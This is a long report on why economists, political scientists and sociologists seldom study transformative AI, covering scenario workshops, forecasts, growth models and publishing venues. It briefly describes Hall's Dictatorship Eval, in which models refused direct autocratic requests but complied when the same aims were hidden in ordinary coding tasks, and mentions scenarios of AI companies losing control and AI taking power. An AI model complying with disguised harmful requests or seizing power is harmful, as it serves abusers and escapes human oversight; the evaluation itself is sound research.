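The crisis did come, but the post treats that as irrelevant, and a later scenario shows why. In 2017 and 2018 the students worked on a scenario in which a pandemic started in East and Central Africa in 2024. When Covid-19 arrived, Gilbert and Whitlark compared it with the scenario. The organizers had foreseen closed borders, emergency flights home and a larger role for local governments and private groups. But they had also assumed that poor countries would suffer most, that the World Health Organization would play a central and constructive role, and that the United States would cope. They had even added a plot to infect the Saudi king because they worried that a pandemic wasn't political enough. The exercise was a mediocre forecast, but it raised questions about borders and public health years before Covid-19.

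### What came of the exercise

When the organizers surveyed former participants in spring 2025, over 70% of respondents said they use scenarios in their teaching at least sometimes. The effect on research was smaller. Two thirds said the workshop had influenced their topics or methods "slightly" or "moderately", and fewer than 10% said "very much", which leaves about a quarter who reported no influence. The organizers mention dissertations, conference papers and journal articles that drew on ideas from the workshop, but don't say how many there were. The participants were students who had applied to a scenario workshop, so the effect on a typical political scientist would presumably be even smaller.

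Part of the reason may be that researchers use scenarios to generate ideas, then leave them out of the papers they submit. A student who imagines a world of collapsing institutions, for example, writes a paper about how institutions survived the 1970s. This makes the work publishable, but it also means that twenty years of scenario exercises have done little to make scenarios acceptable as findings. Sus and Hadeed, who ran a similar exercise with 21 experts in Berlin in 2018, wanted scholars to use scenario analysis as a research method in its own right. They described international relations scholarship in 2020 as still hesitant to do so. They also cite a view among scenario planners that the purpose is to improve strategy rather than produce testable knowledge. A referee at a political science journal could reasonably reject a paper on those grounds.

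Scenarios are more common in area studies, where scholars specialize in one country or region. *Comparing Political Futures* lists 74 publications that develop them, many about China, Europe, India or Russia, and finds their results unimpressive. It traces the technique from Herman Kahn's Cold War work at RAND, through the oil company Shell, to universities, where scholars adopted the vocabulary but little of the methodology. These scholars tend to offer a standard range of futures and pay too little attention to existing knowledge in their own disciplines. The article borrows the phrase "something of a cop-out" for this kind of work. A scholar who describes three possible futures for Russia without choosing between them can hardly be wrong. According to the article, scenarios are more useful for designing policy.

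Much scenario work on AI is open to the same complaint. Restrepo's model avoids it because its conclusions follow from stated assumptions. Political scientists who want to publish scenarios as findings would probably also need to derive each scenario from a theory, so that it is more than a story.

Bridging the Gap also avoids utopian and dystopian extremes in its scenarios, because the organizers want students to face the kind of trade-offs policymakers face. This is sensible teaching, but those extremes include human extinction and the end of scarcity, two of the outcomes that people who worry about transformative AI most want studied. A scenario in which AI makes a few companies richer than most governments would be allowed, and it could lead a student to a good dissertation on how states dealt with the East India Company. A scenario in which AI systems take power from governments altogether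 would probably be too extreme.

The 2026 report also touches on reputation. Every year, at least one student is relieved to have found a "safe space" for interests they had hidden to satisfy their discipline. In the early years, many participants hesitated to tell their advisers that they cared about policy. More than three quarters of the former participants who answered the survey now say their institutions recognize or reward public or policy engagement at least moderately. So norms in political science can change within one academic generation. But this change concerns policy work, and a department that values a colleague's op-ed on sanctions may still disapprove of a paper on superintelligence.

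### What political scientists write about AI

Political scientists do study AI. APSA created its task force in the fall of 2025 to lay a foundation for the empirical study of how AI affects politics and governance (APSA 2026). This empirical focus favors systems that already exist. So do most of the themes that run through several chapters of *Artificial Intelligence, Politics, and Political Science* (2026), the volume that Nathaniel Persily and colleagues edited for the task force. The *Introduction* lists these themes as the power of a few AI corporations, bias, model outputs that nobody can replicate, and the lack of agreed benchmarks. The first could lead to questions about transformative AI, but the other three are problems with today's models. According to the volume's description, attitudes toward AI range from utopian to dystopian, many people think the technology is overhyped, at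 least in the short term, and academics can barely keep up with it.

Farrell has given the fullest explanation of why a political scientist who follows AI closely might still refuse to study AGI. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, which began as a 2025 keynote address to Italian political scientists, he argues that two rival views of AI both miss the most interesting part. One is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors in which companies use AI to speed up AI research and lose control of the results within a few years. The other is the view of Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a "normal technology" that society will adopt slowly.

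The alternative comes largely from a 2010 essay by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who argued that the singularity, the moment when technology transforms life beyond recognition, had already happened and that we call it the Industrial Revolution. It gave people markets and bureaucracies, vast impersonal systems that process information and that nobody fully controls. Prices condense what millions of buyers and sellers know, and official categories condense the details of people's lives into something a government can act on. Farrell sees large language models as another such system, one that condenses written culture. On this view, political scientists should ask how the models change people's relations with each other and with existing institutions. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) are blunter in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, where they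 call the talk of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived".

This is a principled reason to work on something else, and it has nothing to do with journals or promotion committees. Farrell also complains that social scientists aren't ready for the task. He points out, drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, that the social sciences took shape around the problems of the nineteenth century, with economists studying markets, political scientists studying states and sociologists studying social order. No discipline has AI as its subject. Individual scholars work on it, but they are too few and don't debate it systematically.

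I think Farrell and the AGI camp disagree less about the size of the change than about its speed and who or what drives it. A technology that continues the Industrial Revolution could easily be transformative in this report's sense. But the comparison with markets works better for a system that summarizes text than for one that carries out a month of scientific research by itself, which is the case the AGI camp cares about.

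*AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, published by Perry World House, a global affairs center at the University of Pennsylvania, dismisses *AI 2027* as "speculative science fiction". A young security scholar who reads this in a respectable venue may conclude that writing a similar scenario could draw the same response from colleagues.

Hall instead tries to get around the lack of data by creating some. With AI coding tools, a small team can now build and test a new political system. For the Dictatorship Eval, Hall's lab wrote 138 requests that an aspiring autocrat might make, at six levels of difficulty, and gave them to five leading models. Claude and ChatGPT refused every direct request, while Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. When the researchers hid the same purposes inside ordinary-looking coding tasks, all five models complied almost every time. These results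 give a partial answer, for the models of early 2026, to the question of whether AI would serve a dictator. The method can't test systems that nobody has built, but researchers can repeat it on each new model and track the trend.

Hall's *Building Political Superintelligence* calls how to build political superintelligence "the political science question of our time". The term overstates the project, since Hall means tools that help citizens and their representatives, not a machine that solves politics. Still, Hall is a tenured Stanford professor using the word "superintelligence" in public without apparent embarrassment.

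Political theorists have the least excuse for waiting, because they ask what people ought to do and don't need a dataset to answer. Lazar and Pascal argue in *AGI and Democracy* that the time to ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI is before anyone has achieved it. Companies are trying to build it now, and the public may not get another chance to influence them. The argument holds even if the companies have only a modest chance of succeeding.

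Some people who take the subject seriously leave academia. One international relations scholar, who had advised governments and militaries and spent years thinking about how AI would change life in peace and war, announced in a farewell post on Duck of Minerva that they were joining a leading AI company. They warned readers that they would blog less freely in the new job. One departure is weak evidence, but if it is typical, the discipline is losing some of the people most likely to do this work, along with their public comments.

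### Sociology and the study of expectations

Sociologists approach the future differently and can study claims about AGI without deciding whether to believe them. The sociology of expectations treats a forecast as a social fact, something that has effects because people believe it or act as if they did. The economic sociologist Jens Beckert argued in *Imagined Futures* (2016) that investors and firms can't calculate an open future, so they rely on stories about it that they find credible. Beckert calls these stories "fictional expectations", whether or not they turn out to be true. Ann Mische has applied a related approach to politics, studying the futures that people describe in public debate.

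Suppose the head of an AI company announces that AGI is three years away. Investors who believe this buy shares, and the company spends the money on chips. Its rivals may privately doubt the forecast, but they spend too because the risk of being wrong is too great. Officials hear the same date from several companies and make it easier to build data centers. Whether or not AGI arrives in three years, a sociologist can follow every step through prospectuses, lobbying records and interviews, and ask who gained at each point.

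Several recent critics of AGI reason along these lines, though not all of them are sociologists. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of imminent AGI is "tilting the scales" in debates about AI's current effects on society. For example, a regulator who expects AI to cure cancer in two years may be reluctant to delay it because of a biased hiring tool.

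Sociologists also study the people who make scenarios. *The pathos of process*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's meeting in August 2026, examines the social and political effects of exercises in which mixed and sometimes hostile groups imagine how a shared future might unfold. Organizers have used these exercises since the 1990s on subjects from transitions out of armed conflict to food security. The political scientists at Bridging the Gap use scenarios to find research topics, whereas this sociologist studies the scenario exercises themselves.

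### What the study of expectations gains and leaves out

This approach avoids the lack of evidence that stops many other researchers, because speeches, contracts and budgets that mention AGI already exist. A sociologist can analyze them with familiar methods and submit the result to a familiar journal, and the findings will hold up whether the technology succeeds or fails. The findings would also be useful to people who take AGI seriously. Anyone who wants to slow a race between companies needs to know how much of it is driven by each company's beliefs about the others.

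People who use this approach don't always acknowledge that belief can raise money but can't make a machine work. Inventors of perpetual motion machines found investors for centuries, and none of the machines ran. Expectations can help bring about AGI only if it is technically possible, which is the question the sociologist agreed to set aside. An account of AI progress that mentions only belief and money therefore leaves out a major part of the explanation.

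Scholars who set the question aside can still end up answering it. A title that includes the word "mythology", for example, implies an answer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* complains that people who write speculative non-fiction about AGI are less careful than novelists, who seldom claim to be prophets. That may be fair, but skeptical forecasts are social facts too. A ministry that expects AI to spread slowly will put off retraining programs and tax reform, and some industries will welcome the delay. A consistent sociologist of expectations would study how that belief spreads and whom it serves as impartially as they study predictions of AGI.

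The larger omission is what would follow if the forecasts came true. Researchers can trace how the promise of AGI moves billions of dollars without asking how people would live once machines did most of the work. Chan and colleagues took up that question at Google DeepMind. The *Current Sociology* article on AI as a threat to humanity shows that at least one journal will publish work that takes an extreme outcome seriously.

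Evidence about motives is thinnest for sociologists. In political science, Farrell and Hall explain their choices at length, and workshop participants over twenty years have talked about what they hid from their advisers. For sociology, there is little evidence beyond the published work. Sociologists may think the claims about AGI are hype, or they may study the hype because that is a safer way to get a paper accepted. The published work fits both explanations equally well.

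## The case for caution about speculative AI research

Scholars may avoid transformative AI, and editors may reject papers about it, for reasons other than timidity or bias. They may think that nobody can check such work, that economics has little to offer on the most extreme outcomes, or that the technology won't do what its makers expect. These arguments are independent, and some are stronger than others.

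### Work that nobody can check

When an economist estimates how a training program affected wages, a referee can ask for the data, rerun the code and try a different comparison group. Other economists can look for the same effect in another country. Few such checks are possible for a paper about the economy after AGI. A referee can verify that the conclusions follow from the author's assumptions, but no existing data would settle whether the assumptions are right. Many sets of assumptions seem plausible, so an author who wants a particular conclusion can usually find a set that leads to it.

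Suppose an editor receives forty speculative papers on transformative AI, each internally consistent but most contradicting the others. The editor might choose by how famous the author is or how alarming the conclusion sounds, and both are worse criteria than whether the data support the claim. The published papers would then look like findings because a good journal had printed them. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes a similar danger in its subtitle, that speculation "gets laundered through pseudo-quantification".

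The track record gives this worry some support. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a forecast of the world in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". Its predictions about society were, on the whole, wrong even about the direction of change, as Kokotajlo conceded. Social scientists would mostly be making predictions about society. However, Kokotajlo is only one forecaster, and he is not a social scientist.

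Kokotajlo's case also shows that people can check speculation if they wait. A five-year wait takes up most of a tenure clock, but some checks are available sooner. The economist Tom Cunningham (2025) mentions two in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*. William Nordhaus worked out how an approaching economic singularity should show up in the statistics, including faster growth and a rising share of income for capital, and found little sign of it. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI, because people who expect to be either much richer or dead have less reason to save. Rates had not risen that way when Cunningham wrote.

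Nordhaus's paper appeared in *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021, so at least one good journal has accepted a test of this kind. The two tests can show whether the change has started and whether investors expect it, but not what AGI would do to the economy. They at least give a referee evidence to check as well as algebra.

### One equation, opposite futures

The complaint that results follow from assumptions is easiest to judge with an example. Take an economy with only two inputs, AI work (M) and human work (H), and a formula that economists use all the time:

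Y = (½M^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, and ρ determines how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is infinite, an hour of AI work can stand in for an hour of human work anywhere. When σ is 0.5, the two are poor substitutes, rather like planes and pilots. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of M × H.)

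Let M and H both start at 1, so that output is 1 and people earn half of it. Human work then stays the same while AI work doubles every year for ten years, reaching 1,024. If everyone earns what their last hour of work adds to output, the results are:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output (start = 1) | Growth in the tenth year | People's share of income (start = 50%) | Wage (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
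| Infinite | 512.5 | 100% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 2 | 272 | 95% | 3% | 16.5 |
| 1 | 32 | 41% | 50% | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 4 |

With perfect substitution, growth is explosive and people's share of income nearly disappears, as in Restrepo's model. With an elasticity of 0.5, the economy can at most double, however many AI systems it has, and people receive nearly all the income because human labor is the bottleneck. Wages are highest at intermediate elasticities. They don't fall even under perfect substitution, though they easily could in a model where people and machines both needed land or energy.

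More elaborate models give much the same results. *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey by Trammell and Korinek, covers models in which AI makes capital a better substitute for labor, and concludes that this typically speeds up growth and lowers labor's share. *Taking AGI Literally* (Cunningham, 2026) defines AGI as AI that can do every task any human can, including physical ones, which by definition puts the economy in the top row of the table. The draft starts with 100 million human-equivalent AI systems, doubling every year, and adds them to the workforce in a textbook model where labor earns two thirds of income. It also cites work by Philippe Aghion and colleagues that is closer to the bottom row, in which firms automate one task after another but growth stays ordinary because the tasks are strong complements.

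Cunningham's draft contains an error that any referee could catch. It puts the immediate gain in GDP from doubling the workforce at a third, but the correct figure is about 59%, because two to the power of two thirds is about 1.59. The error doesn't undermine the argument, since capital would also grow and push the economy toward doubling each year until land, energy or minerals ran short. But it shows that peer review can improve a paper even when nobody can observe its subject.

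A skeptic could still call this method worthless because it gives an explosion or a standstill depending on the value of σ. I think that objection is fair against an author who picks one value and reports a single future. But the table also shows that we need to find out which work AI can't take over and how much else depends on it. In the bottom row, going from a thousand AI systems to a million would hardly affect output, so a better forecast of their number wouldn't help.

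Researchers can collect evidence on that now. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, each engineer would finish at most 1.5 times as much if the rest took as long as before.

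An AI that could also decide what to build would remove that limit. So σ can change, and an estimate based on this year's systems may be wrong for next year's. This is the part of the uncheckability argument that is correct. The sensible response is to show results for a range of values. Trammell and Korinek similarly set out to survey a "vast range of possibilities" instead of predicting one. A referee could reasonably demand the same of any scenario paper.

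### Whether economics has much to say

Some people who take transformative AI seriously think economists are right to say little about it. A LessWrong commenter argued this in 2026, replying to a post that complained that fewer than a dozen economists took the subject seriously. To show that the profession had heard of the idea, the commenter cited a June 2025 publication from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that considered both human extinction and extreme abundance. The commenter argued that economics is about allocating scarce resources, and that if humans went extinct there would be no scarcity to study. If AI turns out to be ordinary, growth will be slightly faster and existing models will be adequate. If thinking becomes practically free, the world will be so different that a technical paper about it would be guesswork.

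This would explain why an economist who fully believes in AGI might still write nothing about it. Another worry is that economists' habits of thought would mislead them. A commenter on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* compared this to AI safety researchers' fear that a system trained on familiar cases will fail on unfamiliar ones. Economists learned from two centuries in which machines mostly made workers better off. A commenter on *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* was most excited by work that relaxes standard assumptions or maps out the politics of societies with powerful AI. That sounds right, but it is a reason to improve economic research on AI rather than do less of it.

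I don't find the argument from scarcity convincing. People who might go extinct have to decide beforehand how much to spend on preventing it and how much risk to accept for the sake of growth. Economists routinely put a price on the risk of death, and Charles Jones has applied the same reasoning to AI. As for abundance, making thinking free wouldn't create more land or copper. In the top row of the table, almost all income goes to whoever owns the machines, and who should own them is plainly an economic question.

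The three-way division also skips the years in between. Brynjolfsson and colleagues include the dynamics of the transition among their nine challenges, along with who holds decision-making power. Economists have already found that wages could rise before they collapse, which isn't obvious. Cunningham knows of only two very concrete economic forecasts of AGI. In one, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, GDP triples over fifteen years, while wages rise a little and then collapse once machines can do everything. In the other, a model called GATE from the research group Epoch AI, full automation arrives in 2034, with world output already ten times higher, and wages rise dramatically before they collapse. If either forecast is even roughly right, a finance ministry that relied on wages as its warning signal would see them rise until it was nearly too late to act.

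The commenter does have a point about what comes after the transition. Economists have no special insight into what people would want once they had everything money can buy, or into who would govern them. Sociologists and political theorists are better placed to answer those questions.

### No agreed definition and no standard model

Cunningham's 2025 notes from an AI conference describe a problem that would remain even if every editor were sympathetic. People use terms like "strong AI", "transformative AI", "AGI" and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence), but there is no standard way to define what an AI system can do. Cunningham thinks the best concrete measure is the time horizon devised by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. It rates a system by how long the tasks it can do would take a person. An economist could then ask what happens when AI can do a task that takes a person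 a month.

Even METR's measure, which is in hours, is hard to use in a growth model. Models like the one above use an elasticity, and others use the share of all tasks that AI can perform. Economists have no accepted way to convert hours into either, so two economists could agree completely about what today's AI can do and still put different numbers into their models.

Published forecasts already suffer from this confusion. Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect comes to about 0.06% a year, and one by Aghion and Simon Bunel to about 1% a year. In GATE, output grows tenfold in about a decade. Cunningham points out that the first two estimates effectively assume that AI will never improve after the time of writing. They and GATE therefore measure different things, even though they look like rival estimates. Economists' survey answers about AI and growth may have the same problem.

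The lack of theory also makes data less useful. Various teams now record what AI models can do, who uses them and what happens to hiring. Cunningham compares this to collecting Covid samples without working on a theory of how epidemics spread.

Changing incentives would not fix this directly. Even if a top journal promised to welcome papers on AGI, its referees still couldn't tell whether two of them had studied the same thing. Cunningham suggests tracking measures of efficiency that have improved steadily for decades, such as transistor density and corn yields, to see whether they start improving faster. Cunningham also suggests paying a couple of dozen graduate students to write five-page forecasts, with prizes for the most compelling ones. Funding wouldn't guarantee a theory, but it would give people who might develop one time to work on it.

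### AI as a normal technology

The most influential argument against the premise itself is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which were transformative but took decades to change the economy. In their account, researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and finally organizations rearrange themselves around them. Each step can only happen so fast, and the last is the slowest. Factory owners who simply replaced their steam engines with electric generators gained little. It took about forty years to work out that electricity let them reorganize the whole factory around an assembly line.

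Narayanan and Kapoor also argue explicitly against looking too far ahead. In their example, someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would be like, but would have wasted their time trying to predict computers. The essay describes a world with much more advanced AI than existed in 2025, but they do not consider it "necessary or useful" to envision what comes after that. A referee could cite this when rejecting a paper on the economy after full automation. However, the essay can also be criticized as uncheckable, since it aims to state a worldview and gives no probabilities.

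History mostly supports this caution. As The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out, neither steam nor electricity nor computers pushed trend growth in GDP per person above 3% a year in the leading economy. The article allows that growth could accelerate, as it once did from almost nothing. Narayanan's keynote adds some recent evidence. Over roughly two years, the accuracy of leading AI agents rose sharply, but their reliability, which includes whether they succeed every time on the same task, improved by only five or ten percentage points. Employment of radiologists has grown since Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that the job would be practically extinct within five years. Translators' employment has stayed roughly stable, although AI came close to human quality in translation nearly ten years ago.

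Slow adoption alone isn't enough to support the argument, however. Cunningham considers an economy whose potential output doubles every year, but where adoption is so slow that actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap each year. After five years, potential output is 32 times its starting level, and by my calculation actual output has almost tripled. To avoid that result, Narayanan and Kapoor also need potential output to grow much more slowly, which means AI must leave important bottlenecks in place, so the disagreement again depends on σ. Their favorite example is clinical trials, which can take ten to fifteen years however quickly somebody designs the drug.

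The reply *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Electricity couldn't redesign a factory, but a sufficiently good AI agent might help redesign a company. Whether AI can do this is partly an empirical question, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed.

In November, Anthropic's AI model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. In July, Narayanan had said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great feats of human scientific creativity, with perhaps a few exceptions in narrow domains. That now looks much too pessimistic, at least for mathematics.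 Narayanan's distinction between tasks with answers that a machine can verify and tasks without them holds up better, because a machine can verify a proof.

For the second kind, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers is a tiny sample, and the team plans to repeat the test with newer models. Even the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, writes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that it is "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

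An economist can still doubt that full automation is close, but ignoring the possibility is harder to justify. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil, the more cautious of the two speakers, put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%. Kokotajlo, the other speaker, put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, well within the careers of today's assistant professors.

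Narayanan and Kapoor don't ignore transformative AI either. The keynote describes AI as transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which meets the usual definition of transformative AI, and says their framework holds only "unless and until" something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern. The abstract of Narayanan's May seminar, *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), calls the automation of most cognitive labor a possibility "worth taking seriously".

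In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a nonprofit that will test claims about self-improving AI and study what AI does to jobs and institutions. They complain that some people take the technology seriously and others take the bottlenecks seriously, but too few do both. A social scientist who agrees with them has plenty to study about transformative AI, mostly in the decades when organizations are still adapting to it.

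## The case for publishing on preprint servers and forums

A social scientist who wants to study those decades doesn't have to start with a journal. *AI 2027* first appeared on its own website and *AI as Normal Technology* on a research institute's, and it is hard to name a journal article that has shaped the debate as much as either. People who work on AI safety have built a system, largely outside journals, for publishing, criticizing and rewarding research. Some of them think other disciplines should copy it.

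### How AI safety work circulates

Most of this happens on three websites. LessWrong grew out of a community interested in how to reason well, the EA Forum serves effective altruists, and the Alignment Forum is for technical research on making AI systems do what people intend. The Alignment Forum opened in October 2018, according to the EA Forum's article *AI Alignment Forum*, and its founders wanted to connect the leading researchers and bring in new ones. But *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that working in the field isn't enough to become a member. The usual way in is to post a lot of good work on LessWrong.

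Suppose the economist with a model of how to tax an economy without wages takes this route. She writes ten pages, shares the draft with a dozen people who know the subject, and revises it in response to their comments. A week later she posts it on the EA Forum. Readers vote it up or down, and the votes of established users count for more. Within two or three days, somebody has questioned her assumption about who owns the computers, she has corrected the post, and a reader who still disagrees is writing a rebuttal. If the piece looks enough like a paper, she may also put it on arXiv, the preprint server that physicists and computer scientists use.

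Posts like this can lead to a grant or a job, because grantmakers and people who hire for small nonprofits also read the forums. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a new research team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take someone familiar than to check a stranger. Newcomers can also apply to training programs such as MATS, which pairs them with mentors. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years.

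Preprint servers and forums suit people who think there is little time left. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in a field that moves as fast as AI.

### What a journal adds

Posting on a preprint server or forum speeds things up less for economists than it seems to, because they already post working papers. The three years or so that a top journal takes mostly delay credit, not readership. But a forum does speed up criticism. In *All Models Are Wrong, But Some Are Trending*, the political scientist Mike Burnham calls criticism the most valuable resource in academia and observes that famous scholars get most of it, because they sit on more panels and more people discuss their preprints. On a forum, a doctoral student at an obscure university could get thirty comments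 within a week.

The value of forum comments depends on who writes them. Forum readers usually know more about AI than an economics referee, but few of them know public finance. Cunningham's draft understated the gain from doubling the workforce, a mistake that a hundred AI researchers could miss and one growth economist could notice immediately. A journal editor picks two or three specialists and expects them to read the whole paper. A forum post relies on whoever happens to be interested, and a long technical one may attract nobody.

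Journals also keep a permanent, fixed version of a paper that later scholars can find and cite, and so does arXiv. Forum users can rewrite or delete their posts, and the best objection to a post may be in a comment that nobody will cite.

The gap is widest in hiring, where committees treat even a working paper mainly as a promise of a publication. Burnham notes that tenure guidelines don't reward even very useful websites, and thinks that if they did, more scholars would maintain sites like Voteview, which publishes ideology scores for members of Congress. Computer scientists can rely on preprints partly because readers can often see whether the engineering works. Social science findings are harder to check, so committees depend more on the journal's name.

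Burnham would like each discipline to have something closer to arXiv, where an AI system would try to replicate every paper and publish a report on it. That could help a great deal with papers that analyze data. If a paper presents a scenario, the AI reviewer could check the algebra but would have as much trouble judging the premise as a human referee.

### An argument on LessWrong

In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, complained on LessWrong that safety researchers outside universities seldom wrote up their work for machine learning conferences. According to Transformer, they had told Krueger that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. Krueger half-seriously concluded that funders should make proper papers a condition of their grants.

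A researcher who worked on neuroscience and AI safety gave a better defense in the replies. This researcher had published no peer-reviewed papers on AI safety in two years of full-time work and didn't plan to. They argued that aiming for conferences could halve the useful work some people did, and that the loss would be even greater if it changed what they chose to study. In the social sciences, that change in what people study may matter most. On a forum, an economist could simply write a study like Noy and Noy's on institutions for an intelligence explosion.

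The same researcher denied that academics ignore everything outside journals, and was confident that far more neuroscientists knew these ideas than would have if the researcher had spent the time writing papers instead. After reading a journal article closely and contacting its author, the researcher sometimes learned that nobody else had read it closely except the author's collaborators and the referees. Another commenter, who had just moved from neuroscience to LessWrong, said that experts discuss articles in private, whereas everyone can learn from an argument in the comments under a post.

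A critic answered that publication is a public good. Let b be what the author gains from writing a proper paper, s what everybody else gains, and c what it costs to write:

the author will write it if b > c

it is worth writing if b + s > c

If a paper takes six weeks to write and is worth one week of work to its author and twenty to other people, the author won't write it, though somebody should. A researcher whose donors are happy with forum posts gains little personally from writing a paper. An assistant professor has the opposite problem. A paper can help her get tenure, so she may write one even if it has almost no value to other people. One commenter complained about academics who split their results into as many papers as possible.

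Others objected that outsiders don't read or cite forum posts. One commenter had shown some to people in machine learning, who either had never heard of the authors and assumed there was a reason for that, or couldn't connect the argument to any code or mathematics and so couldn't even say it was wrong. Someone who had moved from academia to mainstream machine learning disliked the academic style but still found papers easier to understand than LessWrong posts.

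Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, also came up in the discussion. He has about a hundred academic publications, two big books and some 3,000 blog posts, and one commenter had no doubt that the posts had mattered most. The commenter remarked that nobody mentions Hanson's formal model of the economics of the singularity, even now that it has become relevant. The example is striking, but Hanson had a university post to fall back on. He has warned that amateurs tend to lose their early lead because they prefer informal conversation to harder methods and trust the consensus of a small group of fellow enthusiasts.

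Publishing on forums therefore makes sense for people whose readers, employers and donors all use them. A junior economist who wants to change other economists' minds has little reason to do it, unless she sends the full paper to a journal and posts a summary on a forum, which would take her an extra afternoon or two. Some alignment researchers also want formal review, and *An alignment journal* announces a plan for a journal that would pay its reviewers.

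### Growiec's defense of peer review

Journals repeatedly turned down a paper on human extinction and economic growth that Jakub Growiec, a professor of economics who came to AI from growth theory, wrote with Klaus Prettner. Even so, Growiec argued on LessWrong in November 2025 that the subject needed more peer review.

Growiec's first worry is that if journals won't publish work on transformative AI, people will settle the most important questions with blog posts, videos and, at best, arXiv papers, and controversy will count for more than logic. A commenter asked whether any evidence could change his mind about peer review or whether he took its value on faith. Growiec replied that the only alternatives he knew were working papers with no outside review and edited volumes whose authors often choose the reviewers, and that both were worse at ensuring quality.

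There is some evidence for this worry. A paper described in Transformer compares research on "scheming", in which AI systems pursue hidden goals, to studies of ape language from fifty years ago. The paper warns that a small, close-knit group who expect dangerous AI may read too much into what the systems do, as the ape researchers did with their chimpanzees. But the ape researchers published in peer-reviewed journals, including *Science*, so peer review didn't prevent their mistakes. Referees who share an author's enthusiasm, or who don't know the subject, can miss the same problems as forum readers.

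*Against EA community received wisdom*, an essay on the EA Forum, defends peer review on different grounds. It calls review at prestigious venues the best institution anyone has invented for finding the truth together, and argues that a community should defer to the rest of society if it can't prove its own norms are better. This is sensible advice for work that journals will consider, but it doesn't help much with a paper that no editor will send to a referee.

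The second worry is that policymakers might misjudge what economists think about AI. An official who searches the journals might find Acemoglu's modest estimate of AI's effect on productivity and few scenarios in which AI does far more. The official would then reasonably conclude that economists had ruled those scenarios out, and would be wrong even if every published paper were sound. This mistake seems less likely now that so many leading economists have signed *We Must Act Now*. But a finance ministry can't work out which tax to introduce from an open letter. For that it needs research, and some way of telling good research from bad.

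Growiec wants journals to open up but doesn't ask anyone to stop posting on preprint servers and forums. That position conflicts with the case for posting only when authors don't have time to both post and submit to journals.

### What preprint servers now accept

Several people in the LessWrong discussion recommended arXiv as a compromise, since it looks academic and has no referees. But both arXiv and SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, tightened their rules between late 2025 and late 2026 because AI-written papers were overwhelming their volunteer moderators.

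| When | Server | Rule | Effect on work about transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2025 | arXiv (computer science) | Review and position papers must pass peer review first | Shuts out most scenario essays |
| November 2025, for about three months | SocArXiv | No new papers on AI topics, with some exceptions | Shut out most of it |
| January 2026 | arXiv | New authors need an endorsement from an existing author | Hard on newcomers from other fields |
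| March 2026 | SocArXiv | Moderators look for signs of careless AI-written work | Depends on the moderator |
| May 2026 | arXiv | One-year ban for submitting careless AI-written papers | Small, for careful authors |
| October 2026 | arXiv | Two submissions a month, three active at once | Almost none |

The monthly cap attracted the most attention. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced it as a stopgap after arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, twice as many as two years earlier. Avasthi (2026), a critic, points out that rejected papers count toward the cap. But American economists publish about one journal article a year, so few will reach it. They are more likely to notice the delays, which Gault (2026) reports can last days or weeks even for good papers.

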